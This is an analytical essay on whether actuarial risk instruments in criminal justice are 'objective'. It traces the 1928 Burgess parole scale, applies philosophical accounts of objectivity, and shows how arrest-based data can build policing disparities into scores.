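# Claims of objectivity in actuarial risk assessment, and the historical values they conceal

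## How actuarial risk instruments are built and who calls them objective

An actuarial risk instrument is a fixed statistical rule that turns facts about a person into a score for the likelihood of a future event. In criminal justice, the event is usually a new arrest, a missed court date or a breach of parole, and judges, parole boards, probation officers and police read the score. The method is modeled on insurance, where a company prices a policy by looking up how often people of the same age or occupation have died or made a claim. Similarly, the developer of a criminal justice instrument searches the files of former prisoners or defendants for facts associated with the event, then assigns each new person the rate at which it occurred among the earlier people they most resemble.

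Makers and users of these instruments often call them objective. They may mean that any two officers would get the same score from the same file, that the score accurately predicts what happens later, that it favours no group, or that it involves no one's opinion. An instrument can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others. The distinction matters because the files come from police, courts and prisons that have not always treated people alike, and because developers, agencies and legislatures make many choices about how to turn a file into a score.

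### Rules and judgment

Before Illinois had a statistical rule for parole, it relied on clinical judgment, the unaided opinion of an official. Harcourt (2003) reports in *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category* that four officials were responsible for more than seven thousand prisoners in the mid-1920s. They spent two or three minutes on an inmate and read mainly the prosecution's statement and a synopsis of the case. The legislature enlarged the board in 1927, and its members then interviewed a prisoner several times. Even so, in a case that outside researchers thought typical, the board refused parole partly because the prisoner had a reputation with the authorities as "a pretty bad young man".

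In structured professional judgment, an official judges the risk using a list of factors. *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts* (Kent, Fazel and colleagues, 2026) describes the Active Risk Management System, which every police force in England and Wales uses. An officer works through a set of risk and protective factors and then assigns the case a priority. No formula adds up the answers, although the police also use a score from a separate actuarial scale.

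An actuarial instrument uses arithmetic for that last step. The psychologist Paul Meehl, whose definition Harcourt adopts, called this "the mechanical combining of information for classification purposes". People still have to enter the facts and decide what action a given score justifies.

The boundary between these methods can blur in use. DASH, a British questionnaire for domestic abuse cases, was designed to structure a conversation between an officer and a victim. Its gradings now determine who gets specialist protection, so it works as a prediction even if no one attaches a probability to it. Kent and colleagues cite a study in which officers' predictions using DASH were little better than chance.

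### The Illinois parole study

The first actuarial instrument that a parole board adopted came out of a scandal. *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Stevenson and Cox, 2026) recounts how prisoners killed an Illinois deputy warden during an escape in 1926, and police who searched the office found letters showing that he and other officials had been selling parole for cash and political favours. The governor appointed a commission of outside experts, including Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago. Burgess was not primarily a statistician and sat in on a colleague's course to refresh his statistics. His part of the commission's 1928 report shows every step in building an instrument, and developers still follow the same order.

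Burgess began with 1,000 consecutive parolees from each of three Illinois institutions, Joliet, Menard and Pontiac, counting back from December 31, 1924. Every man had been released at least two and a half years before the inquiry.

The next step was to choose the target outcome, the recorded event that the instrument is meant to predict. Burgess chose parole violation as it appeared in the official files. By that measure, 28.4% of the men paroled from Joliet failed, compared with 26.5% from Menard and 22.1% from Pontiac. George Vold, a sociologist who tried the method on Minnesota prisoners, soon pointed out that it counted a man as a success even if he broke parole unnoticed or returned to crime the week after his parole ended. In *Prediction Methods and Parole* (1931), Vold still thought the outcome worth predicting, because a parole board has to choose whom to release regardless of what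 happens to them years later.

For predictors, Burgess studied twenty-two facts about each man and scored twenty-one. Several concerned the crime and the trial: the offence, the number of accomplices, the county, whether the man had pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, the sentence, the time he served, and whether the judge and prosecutor had recommended leniency. Others described his life: his criminal record and "criminal type", his work record, his age, his marriage, his parents' marriage, the size of his community, his kind of neighbourhood, and whether he was a resident or a transient when police arrested him. His punishment record came from the prison, and his mental age, personality type and prognosis came from a psychiatric examination.

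The remaining two were his father's nationality and his "social type". Burgess found the lowest violation rates among recent immigrant groups, such as Italians, Poles and Lithuanians, and the highest among older ones, such as the Irish, British and Germans. He reported numbers for Black prisoners but no violation rate. The eight social types were the farm boy, the recent immigrant, the drunkard, the drug addict, the gangster, the hobo, and two that seem to judge character, the "mean citizen" and the "ne'er-do-well". Vold objected that one man could be a hobo, a drunkard, a gangster and a drug addict at the same time, and doubted that anyone else could sort a thousand files the way Burgess had.

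Stevenson and Cox trace much of this list to eugenic criminology, the doctrine that crime comes mostly from people of inferior inheritance. Their evidence about Burgess is mixed. He belonged to the American Eugenics Society, and a textbook he co-wrote reprinted a eugenicist's advice on who should not marry whom. Yet he wrote little about biological causes, and another historian they cite thinks he believed that society made the criminal. The evidence from the form is stronger. Anyone who filled it in had to sort men by mental age and social type, and Burgess's notes show that two of the nine kinds of neighbourhood were defined by race. When his assistant Clark Tibbitts built a version for Pontiac in 1931, being Black counted against a man.

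Burgess weighted every factor equally, so father's nationality counted as much as a criminal record. He gave a man one point for each factor that placed him in a group with a parole violation rate below his prison's average, and zero otherwise. At Joliet, where the average was 28.4%, the rate was 44.4% for men with no work record, 30.3% for casual workers, 24.3% for irregular workers and 12.2% for regular workers. Regular and irregular workers therefore got a point. Casual workers, whose rate was about two percentage points above the average, got the same zero as men with no work record, whose rate was sixteen percentage points above it.

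Under the rule, the same label could also score differently at different prisons. Hobos violated parole at a rate of 70.5% at Joliet and 14.3% at Pontiac, so the label would earn a man a point at Pontiac but not at Joliet. Whatever caused the gap, it shows that hobos had no fixed violation rate.

Adding up the points gives the score, and grouping the scores gives the categories. For the 1,000 Joliet men, Vold gives the size and violation rate of each group, from which the number of violators follows:

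| Points out of 21 | Men | Violators | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1 | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 3 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 91 | 8 | 8.8% |
| 12 | 106 | 16 | 15.1% |
| 11 | 110 | 25 | 22.7% |
| 10 | 88 | 30 | 34.1% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 126 | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 57 | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 19 | 76.0% |

The spread is impressive for such crude arithmetic. No single factor had separated the men nearly as well, and most earlier researchers who looked at one factor at a time had concluded that the files were useless.

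The last step is to use the table in parole decisions. In 1933 the Illinois legislature provided for sociologists and actuaries to make predictions "in the cases of all men being considered for parole", and the prison at Joliet hired an official with the title "Sociologist and Actuary". Before each hearing the board received a statement of the man's group and its violation rate. Burgess (1936), in *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction*, warned board members against using the rate "too mechanically". They also had a psychiatrist's report, a parole officer's report and the prisoner in front of them. They could not tell from the table whether a particular man in a group with a 30% violation rate would violate parole.

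### Reading the scores

The base rate, a term used throughout later arguments about these instruments, is the share of a group to whom the target outcome happens. In the Joliet figures it is 28.4%. A board that knew nothing else about a man would have to estimate his risk at 28.4%.

Discrimination, in the statistical sense, is the power to rank people who will have the outcome above people who will not. It is usually measured by the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen violator has a riskier score than a randomly chosen non-violator, with ties counting as half. A coin toss gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table above gives Burgess's instrument an AUC of about 0.79. That figure is inflated, because Burgess took his points from the same thousand men he then scored, and a rule nearly always fits the cases that produced it better than it fits new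 ones. Vold was more careful in Minnesota, where he divided his 1,192 cases into two halves and drew up tables for each.

Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed rates. In a well-calibrated instrument, about 30% of people scored at 30% have the outcome. An instrument can rank people well and still be badly calibrated, for instance if every score is twice what it should be. Burgess reported in 1936 that his tables had "worked out in practice" and cited a study that matched outcome to expectation across eighteen groups. In the same address he said that violations at one prison were 24.4% below expectation. At another they were 40% below, or 18.8% after he allowed for the board's habit of choosing good risks. He credited careful selection and better supervision, and he may have been right. But a table that overstates risk by that much is poorly calibrated for the men it is now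 applied to. It is impossible to tell from the figures alone whether the men or the supervision had changed, or whether the table had been wrong for these men from the start.

Errors appear only when someone draws a cut-off, the score at which a person passes from one risk category to the next. Suppose that the Illinois board had treated every Joliet man with nine points or fewer as high risk. The thousand men then divide like this:

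| | Violated parole | Did not violate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk (9 points or fewer) | 202 | 195 | 397 |
| Not high risk (10 or more) | 83 | 520 | 603 |
| Total | 285 | 715 | 1,000 |

The 195 men are false positives, whom the board would have flagged but who kept their parole. The 83 are false negatives, whom the board would have passed but who went on to violate. If the board lowers the cut-off to six points, the false positives fall to 34 and the false negatives rise to 209. The data can't settle which cut-off is better, because that depends on how bad it is to hold a man who would have kept his parole compared with releasing one who would violate it.

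An "error rate" can also mean more than one thing. The 195 false positives are 27% of the men who kept their parole, but 49% of the men the board would have flagged. Much of the later dispute over racial bias in COMPAS was about which fraction to compare.

### Instruments in use now

The method spread slowly. Harcourt notes that by 1961 only one other state used statistical prediction in parole decisions. When more agencies adopted it in the 1970s, they shortened the list of factors and relied more on criminal history. The federal Salient Factor Score had seven factors, most of them about earlier offending. California's first score had four, including race. Many later instruments added factors that can change, such as employment or current drug use, and some developers have replaced adding points with regression or machine learning.

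Kent and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 200 actuarial risk instruments are now available to criminal justice agencies around the world. Stevenson and Cox find that American judges consult them in decisions about bail, sentencing, parole and the conditions of probation.

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is made by a private company, Northpointe, which renamed itself Equivant in 2017. Courts and corrections agencies in several American states use it for decisions from bail to parole. The Public Safety Assessment, which bears the name of the Arnold philanthropy, is one of the most common tools for deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, according to Jorgensen in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*. British probation services use OASys (the Offender Assessment System), which profiles a person's risk of reoffending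 with fairly simple regression models.

### The claims

These instruments have strong support in the American legal establishment. Collins (2018), in *Punishing Risk*, counts more than twenty jurisdictions that use them in sentencing, and notes that the National Center for State Courts, the Conference of Chief Justices and the American Law Institute, in its 2017 model sentencing code, have endorsed them. By her account, supporters promise mostly practical benefits, such as better-targeted rehabilitation and fewer people in prison. Some developers promise less than the instruments' supporters do. The manual for one widely known instrument, the Level of Service Inventory, disavows any use of it to help set "the just penalty", and Collins objects that courts use such tools for that anyway.

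When supporters do speak of objectivity, they usually contrast the instrument with a fallible official. Kent and colleagues write that agencies adopted actuarial tools with the aim of "improving accuracy and enhancing objectivity", which suggests that objectivity is something beyond accuracy. They do not define it, but the failings they list in human assessors roughly indicate what they mean.

One of those failings is inconsistency. Kent and colleagues cite a study in which judges ruled more favourably for defendants soon after a meal break. A formula gives the same score for the same inputs, so consistency is the easiest claim to defend, at least for the arithmetic. It is harder to defend for the coding that comes first, as Vold saw when he asked who else would sort the hobos from the ne'er-do-wells as Burgess had.

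The claim that the tools are accurate is older and stronger. A 2013 report from the Council of State Governments Justice Center, a policy body that works with American state governments, called the actuarial tools of the 1970s and after "a drastic advance" and described unstructured assessments as "not particularly accurate". Eaglin, a critic, sums up the advocates' case in similar terms in *Technologically Distorted Conceptions of Punishment* (2019), writing that officials have always made predictions and the tools make them better. Kent and colleagues argue more cautiously that even a minor improvement in reliability, fairness and accuracy would make an algorithm the lesser of two evils, since someone has to assess the risk anyway. That is probably the best argument for the instruments, and it can be made without calling them objective.

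Claims that the instruments are unbiased usually concern the bias of the person making the decision. Jorgensen describes the original hope as one of "objective measures, insulated from individual irrationality or animus", based on past data on rearrest and reconviction. An instrument can provide that insulation, since a parole officer who dislikes Poles cannot lower a Polish prisoner's score if he enters the facts correctly. But it does not remove any bias that earlier officers introduced into the prisoner's file.

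The strongest claim made for these instruments is that they are free of opinion. The 1928 commission urged the Illinois board to consider "the placing of its work on a scientific basis", and the 2013 report contrasted actuarial tools with "subjective judgments" of risk. Eaglin finds a political version of the claim among reformers who hope that risk tools will allow a "depoliticized" retreat from mass imprisonment. The claim is hard to accept in that form because several factors on Burgess's own list were opinions. The leniency recommendation came from the judge and prosecutor, the prognosis from the psychiatrist, and the social type from whoever read the file. Burgess's colleagues on the commission had found that the statements judges and prosecutors sent to the parole board were often factually wrong. He still used these officials' recommendations as a factor, and a favourable one could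 be worth a point.

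## What "objective" can mean when said of an instrument

Calling a risk instrument objective is partly a way of recommending it. In *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, the philosopher of science Heather Douglas (2004) writes that every use of the word carries the message "I endorse this and you should too". She wanted to know what a listener could check before accepting that endorsement, so she collected what people look at when deciding whether a result is objective. She left out meanings that nobody could test, such as knowledge independent of all human thought. She identified eight senses of objectivity, and a result can have more or less of each.

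### Eight senses and one instrument

Douglas sorts the senses of "objective" by whether one would check people's interactions with the world, one person's reasoning, or the way a group reaches a result. She did not write about risk instruments, but her definitions apply easily enough to Burgess's twenty-one-point scale of 1928.

| Where to look | Sense | What it requires | Burgess's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
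| Dealings with the world | Manipulable | People can use the result as a reliable tool for doing something else | Passes in part |
| Dealings with the world | Convergent | Independent methods lead to the same result | Fails |
| One person's reasoning | Detached | Nobody's wishes take the place of evidence | Passes in part |
| One person's reasoning | Value-free | No values enter the reasoning | Fails |
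| One person's reasoning | Value-neutral | The reasoner takes a balanced position among competing values | Fails |
| A group's procedure | Procedural | The result is the same whoever carries out the procedure | Passes in part |
| A group's procedure | Concordant | Competent observers agree when each judges alone | Passes in part |
| A group's procedure | Interactive | People who disagree can criticize the result and change it | Passes in part |

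Douglas notes that scientists rarely doubt that electrons exist, because they can use them in microscopes to image other things. This is manipulable objectivity, and a parole board could use Burgess's score as a tool too. Almost none of the top-scoring men at Joliet violated parole, so the score gave a board a good way to identify safe releases. The scale was less dependable elsewhere, since the same label could mark a good risk at one prison and a bad one at another. Burgess's tables also later predicted more violations than occurred.

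Douglas illustrates convergence with a birdwatcher who recognizes a species by both its colouring and its song. Agreement between methods supports a result only if the methods are independent, since a shared source of error would affect all of them. Officials of the same courts and prisons wrote down most of Burgess's twenty-one factors, and the same system recorded the parole violations, so the factors and the violations may share the same errors. Showing that the scores meet the standard of convergence would require comparing them with evidence gathered outside the system, such as former prisoners' confidential accounts of what they had done.

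Detachment means not letting one's wishes determine one's beliefs. Burgess's arithmetic met this standard well. The counts favoured recent immigrants, which was not what eugenicists hoped to find, and the points were assigned accordingly. The entries were more vulnerable to bias, because a reader who disliked a man could record him as a "ne'er-do-well", and the violation rate for that type would then partly measure whom the reader disliked.

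People often confuse detachment with freedom from values, and Douglas thinks this confusion is harmful. Ignoring evidence is irrational, but a person can rationally think one kind of mistake worse than another, or study one question because it matters more. Burgess chose parole violation as the outcome to predict and let a father's nationality count towards a man's release. He could not have made either choice on evidence alone, so his scale was not value-free. Douglas would stop using "objective" to mean value-free, and most philosophers of science now reject value-freedom even as an ideal.

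Value-neutrality is a more modest standard. A neutral reviewer of a dispute between industrial jobs and clean air knows that both sides have a case and takes a considered position between them. The comparable dispute in parole is between a prisoner's liberty and other people's safety. Burgess's table left that dispute to the parole board, because it gave violation rates but no cut-off. But nothing about his list of factors suggests that he weighed the objections to scoring a man by his father's birthplace. Taking a middle position would not have helped either. Douglas says that neutrality is the wrong aim when racist values are at one end of the range.

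A procedure is procedurally objective if it gives the same result whoever carries it out. Douglas's example is a multiple-choice exam, where anyone with the answer key will give the same mark. Adding up Burgess's points is objective in this sense, but deciding whether a man is a hobo or a drunkard takes judgment, more like marking an essay. The federal Salient Factor Score comes closer to being fully procedurally objective because its shorter list leaves a clerk less to interpret.

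The same weakness limits concordance, which Douglas measures by polling observers who have not discussed the case. Two readers of a prison file would agree about a man's age and sentence, but Vold doubted that they would agree about his social type. Even unanimous readers might share a blind spot. Interactive objectivity is meant to catch shared blind spots through argument, and Burgess did publish enough for Vold to criticize his categories in detail within three years. Beyond publication, the philosopher Helen Longino, whose work Douglas draws on here, requires that criticism be able to change what a community believes and that critics have something like equal standing. Scholars and officials debated Burgess's scale, but the men it sorted into gangsters and mean citizens had no such standing in that debate.

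Douglas's main conclusion is that no sense guarantees any other. She counts 42 ways in which someone might try to derive a sense in one group from a sense in another, works through the most plausible, and finds that each fails. Objectivity in one sense often promotes objectivity in another, which is why a single word can cover them all. A rigid procedure, for instance, may restrain a biased official and so make detachment more likely. But a developer who shows that two clerks get the same total has not shown that the instrument is objective in any other sense.

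### Mechanical objectivity and institutions under suspicion

The idea that a fixed routine is more objective than a person is fairly recent. Koskinen's *Values and Objectivity* summarizes Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison's history of it. Medieval scholars used "objective" for things as they appear to consciousness, nearly the opposite of the modern meaning. Objectivity became a scientific virtue only in the nineteenth century, after philosophers came to see the observer as an active mind. Scientists then began to fear that this active mind would "prettify, idealize" what it saw, or alter it to fit a theory.

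Daston and Galison use the term "mechanical objectivity" for researchers' attempts to replace their own discretion in making scientific images with "the invariable routines of mechanical reproduction" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity*). Douglas finds three of her senses of objectivity in this ideal. The scientist follows rules (procedural), sets aside personal wishes (detached), and expects more reliable results to follow (convergent). A risk instrument provides the rule-following, but the claim that its results are more reliable has to be tested separately.

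Governments took up the same ideal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that the Nixon administration tied American social security payments to the consumer-price index so that increases would be automatic and not depend on political bargaining. But the payments still depended on a value judgment, because the index is based on the assumption that consumers are better off with the basket of goods they prefer, which is a contested view about what makes a life go well.

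Theodore Porter, a historian of statistics, argues in *Trust in Numbers* and again in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (Porter, 1996) that institutions use numbers mostly to defend themselves against suspicion. This is his explanation for why some adopt such routines while others go on relying on experts. A secure elite can ask people to accept its judgment, but officials without that standing have to show that they have followed a rule.

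His main case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways. For years it dealt with friendly congressional committees whose members wanted projects for their own districts, and nobody examined its calculations closely. A 1936 law then required the benefits of any flood-control project to exceed its costs. Spending and opposition both rose. Electricity companies and railroads sent representatives to hearings to attack the Corps's estimates, and made it explain its sampling, freight forecasts and interest rates.

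Rival agencies caused the Corps more trouble. Both the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. Under a presidential directive, the choice of agency depended on the balance between flood-control and irrigation benefits, but the two agencies measured benefits differently and got contradictory answers. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the fight lasted more than a decade. Officials concluded that they needed uniform methods, and increasingly hired economists to apply them. In Porter's account, the engineers turned to strict calculation because their opponents had made it impossible to defend anything else, not because engineers love numbers.

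American accountants had a similar experience. In the 1920s and 1930s some of their leaders argued that figures alone often mislead, and that the public would do better to rely on a professional's reading of them. Regulators wanted standard categories, and the accountants largely lost. Porter adds that they kept exercising judgment behind an appearance of routine computation.

The Victorian actuaries did better, and their case counts against the view that insurance runs on fixed rules. *In Numbers We Trust* (Ravetz, 1997) retells it from Porter's book. After several insurance scandals, the British government tried to impose standard accounts on the companies. Actuaries and accountants argued that the public should rely on their skill and judgment instead. They said that too much openness might alarm people for no good reason, and that private understandings would regulate the trade well enough.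 In the 1850s a parliamentary committee reported on the industry, and a notice in the actuaries' own journal, *The report from the Select Committee on Assurance Associations*, reported approvingly that the committee's recommendations "tally as nearly as possible" with resolutions the Institute of Actuaries had passed that April.

The match does not prove that the actuaries had swayed the committee, and their obvious interest in avoiding inspection makes their defence of judgment poor evidence that judgment was better. But that defence does show that people who worked with mortality tables every day saw no contradiction between using a table and needing an expert to interpret it. Seventy years later, reformers borrowed the actuary's method for parole because it seemed to offer a way around officials' judgment.

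Illinois fits Porter's account well, since its parole board turned to numbers after a scandal. But distrust can't be the whole explanation, because other states were slow to follow, and the public is unlikely to have trusted all of their parole boards. Porter's claim about suspicion has held up better in politics. *Limits of the Numerical* (2023), a review of a book with that title, notes that falling trust in experts has not reduced the use of numbers in political argument.

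The philosopher Ed Levy objected that Porter had made quantification look shallow. If people trust numbers because they replace human judgment, then numbers would seem to leave out whatever was subtle in that judgment. Levy reexamined one of Porter's central examples, government decisions that depend heavily on science, and argued that Porter's thesis distorted it. He wrote that quantitative work can be complex and profound, that it can lead people to exercise more judgment, and that some of its prestige comes from its merits.

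Porter replied in *On the virtues and disadvantage of quantification for democratic life*. He agreed that the randomized clinical trial, Levy's example, has a persuasive scientific rationale, and maintained that political and social demands have also shaped it. He saw no need to choose between "blind admiration and sweeping rejection".

Levy has a point about Burgess. Burgess's table separated good risks from bad far better than officials skimming the files probably could have. Building it also took a great deal of judgment. Burgess had to define an outcome, invent eight social types and decide what counted as regular work, none of which the old board had needed to spell out. But this defence of quantification is a problem for people who call the instruments objective, because if Levy is right that good numbers involve more judgment, even a good score depends on judgment.

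### From procedural to value-free

Supporters of risk instruments seldom set out their reasons for calling them value-free. The most natural argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The same inputs always give the same score.
2. So no personal judgment enters the scoring.
3. What contains no personal judgment contains no values.
4. So the instrument is value-free.

The first premise is true of the arithmetic, though not always of the coding that comes before it. The second follows if "personal judgment" means the judgment of whoever does the scoring. The third is false, because a rule can contain judgments that other people made earlier. Douglas writes that procedural objectivity "in no way eliminates values". She points to the inputs that a procedure treats as important and the thresholds between outcomes, both of which someone had to choose. Her example is a multiple-choice exam,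 which a machine can mark only after a person has written the questions, decided the answers and set the pass mark.

Tibbitts's Pontiac scale shows that consistent scoring does not make an instrument racially neutral. The scale counted being Black against a man, and every clerk who applied that rule to the same entry would have reached the same total, whatever the clerk thought about race.

The argument is persuasive only if "personal judgment" changes meaning between premises. Premise 2 is true only if the phrase means the clerk's judgment alone, because the developer's judgments are in the scoring rule even if the clerk's are not. Premise 3 is much more plausible if the phrase includes the judgments of everyone involved in making or using the instrument, since values have to come from somebody.

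Suppose an instrument adds one point for each police visit to a person's street in the past year and classes anyone with ten or more points as high risk. Two men of the same age, with the same job and no convictions, live on different streets. Police visited one street twelve times and the other twice. Any clerk with the police log will give the first man twelve points and the second man two, without using discretion or having a chance to favour anyone. By the procedural test, this instrument is nearly perfect, better than Burgess's and probably most in use.

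Yet the ten-point gap reflects other people's decisions. A commander decided where to send patrols, and neighbours decided when to call the police. The developer decided that a police visit to a street should count against everyone who lives there, that a noise complaint should count as much as a stabbing, and that ten points was enough to call a man dangerous. If the commander swaps the patrols next year, the two men's scores will swap too, though neither man has done anything different.

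A defender could answer that police visits may well predict arrest. If they do, the developer has a factual reason for counting them and is not simply acting on prejudice. That reason still doesn't settle whether a man should spend longer in prison because of where the police drove. A developer who left the visits out because that seemed unfair would also be making a value judgment. A separate problem is how much the prediction is worth when the police log is also the source of the arrests.

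An instrument with high procedural objectivity largely keeps the scorer's own values out during scoring, which protects a prisoner who faces a hostile official. Douglas also allows that a fixed procedure may make the values in it easier to see, because somebody has to write it down. A resident can read "one point per police visit" and object to it more easily than to an officer's hunch. But that advantage depends on people seeing the rule and recognizing it as a choice, which they are less likely to do if officials have told them it is free of values.

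### Keeping or dropping the word

Inkeri Koskinen thinks the word is worth keeping, even though it has eight senses and invites this kind of mistake. In *Objectivity in Contexts* (Koskinen, 2021), she proposes that when people call something objective, they mean that they rely on it and that others can safely do so too, because someone has reduced important risks of error that come from human imperfection. She says "rely" rather than "trust" because a method can disappoint its users but cannot betray them. The definition leaves out ordinary slips, so a researcher who misses some data but uses it as soon as a colleague points it out has made a mistake without failing to be objective.

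On this account, anyone who calls an instrument objective must also say which errors it reduces. A points scale does reduce errors that come from an official's mood, haste or dislike of a prisoner. Koskinen warns, however, that methods which screen out individual bias do not work against collective bias, where a whole community shares a slanted view and may not know it. Replacing one researcher with another does not help if both have the same slant. Likewise, if every officer in a city watches the same few streets, the bias remains whichever officer fills in the form, even if a formula replaces them all.

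Koskinen's account is also purely descriptive. She describes what people claim when they use the word, but they can still disagree about which risks are important and whether a method reduces them. A parole board may worry most about inconsistent officials, and a prisoner about a slanted file, so they could disagree about whether the same instrument is objective without either misusing the word. The account is also about errors of knowledge, so it is of little help in judging choices that are not errors. For example, an instrument's predictions might be safe to rely on even if many people would reject its cut-off.

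Koskinen explains that the philosopher Ian Hacking called "objective" an "elevator word", like "true" or "real". Adding "it is true that" to "the cat is on the mat" gives no more information about the cat and only raises the discussion to a higher level. On this view, a person who calls a statement objective is mainly expressing an attitude to it, and perhaps trying to put it beyond criticism.

In *Let's Not Talk About Objectivity*, Hacking (2015) defines objectivity as "the proclaimed absence of this or that vice" and urges philosophers to work on cases. One of his examples is the contest between evidence-based medicine, which relies on trial results, and clinical medicine, which relies more on the doctor. In such disputes, he writes, "we need to think harder, not more objectively". The contest between actuarial and clinical judgment in parole closely resembles this medical one.

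An agency that followed this advice strictly would drop the word "objective" from its brochures. It could still report, if true, that two officers scored the same hundred files and agreed on ninety-five, but it could not use that result to suggest that the scale had no other faults. Koskinen objects that "vice" is an odd name for a bias that a whole community holds without knowing it, so she prefers to speak of risks. For risk instruments the difference is mostly one of wording, since both philosophers would require an agency to say which problem its instrument avoids.

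Matthew Brown argues in *Is Science Really Value Free and Objective?* (Brown, 2019) for abandoning the word "objective", and gives three reasons. The things people call objective have nothing in common except that they are good. The word has no clear opposite, because "subjective" and "biased" are just as muddled. And using it keeps bringing back the ideal of value-free science, which Brown considers both impossible and irresponsible.

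He also considers a defence of the word by Jack Wright, who holds that a claim is objective to the extent that its makers stepped back from whatever in their situation mattered for a given goal. This definition has some appeal for risk instruments. A points scale counts as objective if the goal is consistency between officers, while the street-visit instrument plainly does not if the goal is equal treatment of neighbourhoods. Brown replies that objectivity then depends entirely on the goal. If chemical companies redefined the aim of safety research as freedom from burdensome regulation, research whose makers stepped back from concern about health would count as objective.

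Brown would ask instead about integrity, meaning whether researchers notice the choices they are making, consider the people those choices affect, and claim no more than they know. These questions about developers are often easier to answer than questions about objectivity. The manual of the Level of Service Inventory does fairly well on the last of these, since it disavows any role in punishment. But Brown's approach gives no quick answer to a judge who has a score and has never met the developer, and such judges are the people agencies are addressing when they call an instrument objective.

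Critics of colonialism and of male dominance reached a similar position long before Brown, and with more anger. Frantz Fanon wrote that for the colonized subject "objectivity is always directed against him". But Koskinen reports that many feminist philosophers now side with Sandra Harding, who considers the word too powerful to give up and would rather expose its misuse. Koskinen also doubts that the word always implies freedom from values, because moral philosophers have long debated whether values themselves can be objective.

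She is right about philosophers, but legislators and judges are more likely to see "objective" used as the Justice Center uses it, to contrast actuarial tools with subjective judgment, and that use suggests just what Brown fears. But agencies are unlikely to drop the word on a philosopher's advice. Harding's approach is more practical, because a defence lawyer can ask an agency which sense of the word it means and what evidence it has that the instrument is objective in that sense.

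## Arrest records as a measure of crime

Judges and parole boards want to know whether a person will commit another crime. Nobody has a record of every crime a person commits, so developers use a proxy, usually arrest. As with the street-visit instrument, the police therefore supply much of the information behind a score and also the events that researchers use to check it. Vold's objection that Burgess counted unnoticed violators as successes was an early sign of the difficulty.

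### How an offence becomes a record

*The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) describes the process from offence to conviction. Police mainly learn of an offence when a victim or witness reports it, or when officers discover it by looking, as they do with drug possession and drunk driving. They do not record every reported incident. An officer can arrest the person, issue a fine or citation, or give an informal warning that may never be recorded. After an arrest, officials decide whether to charge the person, and a court decides whether to convict.

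Most offences do not lead to an arrest. *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records* (Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues, 2023) estimates that police hear about roughly half of violent offences in the United States, and that about one in five violent offences ends in an arrest.

If every offence were equally likely to lead to arrest, these losses would do limited damage. An instrument would understate everyone's risk, but it could still rank people roughly correctly. The greater danger is differential enforcement, where the same conduct is more likely to be discovered, recorded and punished in some groups than in others. Drug offences are the clearest case. Using a national survey of self-reported behaviour, Zilka and colleagues found that Black and Hispanic men who admitted to drug offences or drunk driving were more likely to have been arrested than white men who admitted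 to the same things.

Uneven policing can bias the outcome a risk assessment tool is built to predict. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely than others, more of its residents' new offences lead to arrest, and a developer who counts arrests as failures will record more failures there.

Uneven policing can also bias the predictors, because the same police made the past arrests. Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2018), in *Interventions over Predictions*, recount that criminal history appealed to developers in the 1970s partly because people saw such fixed facts as "both objective and highly predictive". But a man with one arrest for drug possession may have used drugs no more often than a neighbour with none. The mix of offences in a criminal record can also mislead, since some kinds of crime lead to arrest much more often than others.

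Finally, it can bias the sample, the set of people whose files the developer has. Burgess studied only men whom the board had already paroled, so he had no outcomes for the men it had refused. Developers of pretrial instruments similarly cannot observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. People who have never been arrested are usually missing, while frequent offenders are overrepresented. Someone who commits twenty burglaries, each with a 5% chance of arrest, has about a 64% chance of being arrested at least once. Someone who commits a single burglary with a 20% chance of arrest is much less likely to enter the files.

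### Why validation can miss the fault

Suppose two groups, each of 1,000 people, behave the same way, and 300 people in each group reoffend. Police arrest 30% of the reoffenders in one group, which is lightly policed, and 60% in the other, which is heavily policed. They never arrest anyone by mistake.

| | Lightly policed group | Heavily policed group |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who reoffend | 300 | 300 |
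| Reoffenders whom police arrest | 30% | 60% |
| Arrests | 90 | 180 |
| Reoffending rate according to the records | 9% | 18% |
| True reoffending rate | 30% | 30% |

An instrument fitted to these records will assign a risk of 9% to members of the lightly policed group and 18% to members of the heavily policed group, although the two groups are equally likely to reoffend.

A careful agency would then validate the instrument by scoring new people and tracking their arrests. If policing stays the same, the new records will show the predicted arrest rates of 9% and 18%, so the instrument will look perfectly calibrated in both groups. It will also seem to rank people somewhat better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.60 when arrest is the outcome. If the agency could observe reoffending itself, it would find an AUC of 0.5, which is chance level. A larger sample would not help, because it would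 only make the estimates of the arrest rates more precise.

Leaving the group out of the formula does not solve the problem if the formula includes past arrests. Suppose the same 300 people in each group had each committed one earlier offence, and police had arrested them at the same rates of 30% and 60%. Now 90 people in the lightly policed group have a record, and police arrest 27 of them again. In the heavily policed group, 180 people have a record, and police arrest 108 of them again. A developer who pools the groups will find that half of all people with a record are arrested again, compared with 7.8% of people without one. Using these rates as risk scores gives the lightly policed group an average risk of 11.6% and the heavily policed group 15.4%. The gap is smaller than before, but it still comes entirely from differences in policing.

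A standard test for group bias would then give a misleading result. Among people with a score of 50%, police arrest 30% of those in the lightly policed group and 60% of those in the heavily policed group. A researcher who treated arrests as an accurate measure of crime would conclude that the instrument was too harsh on the lightly policed group and too lenient on the heavily policed one.

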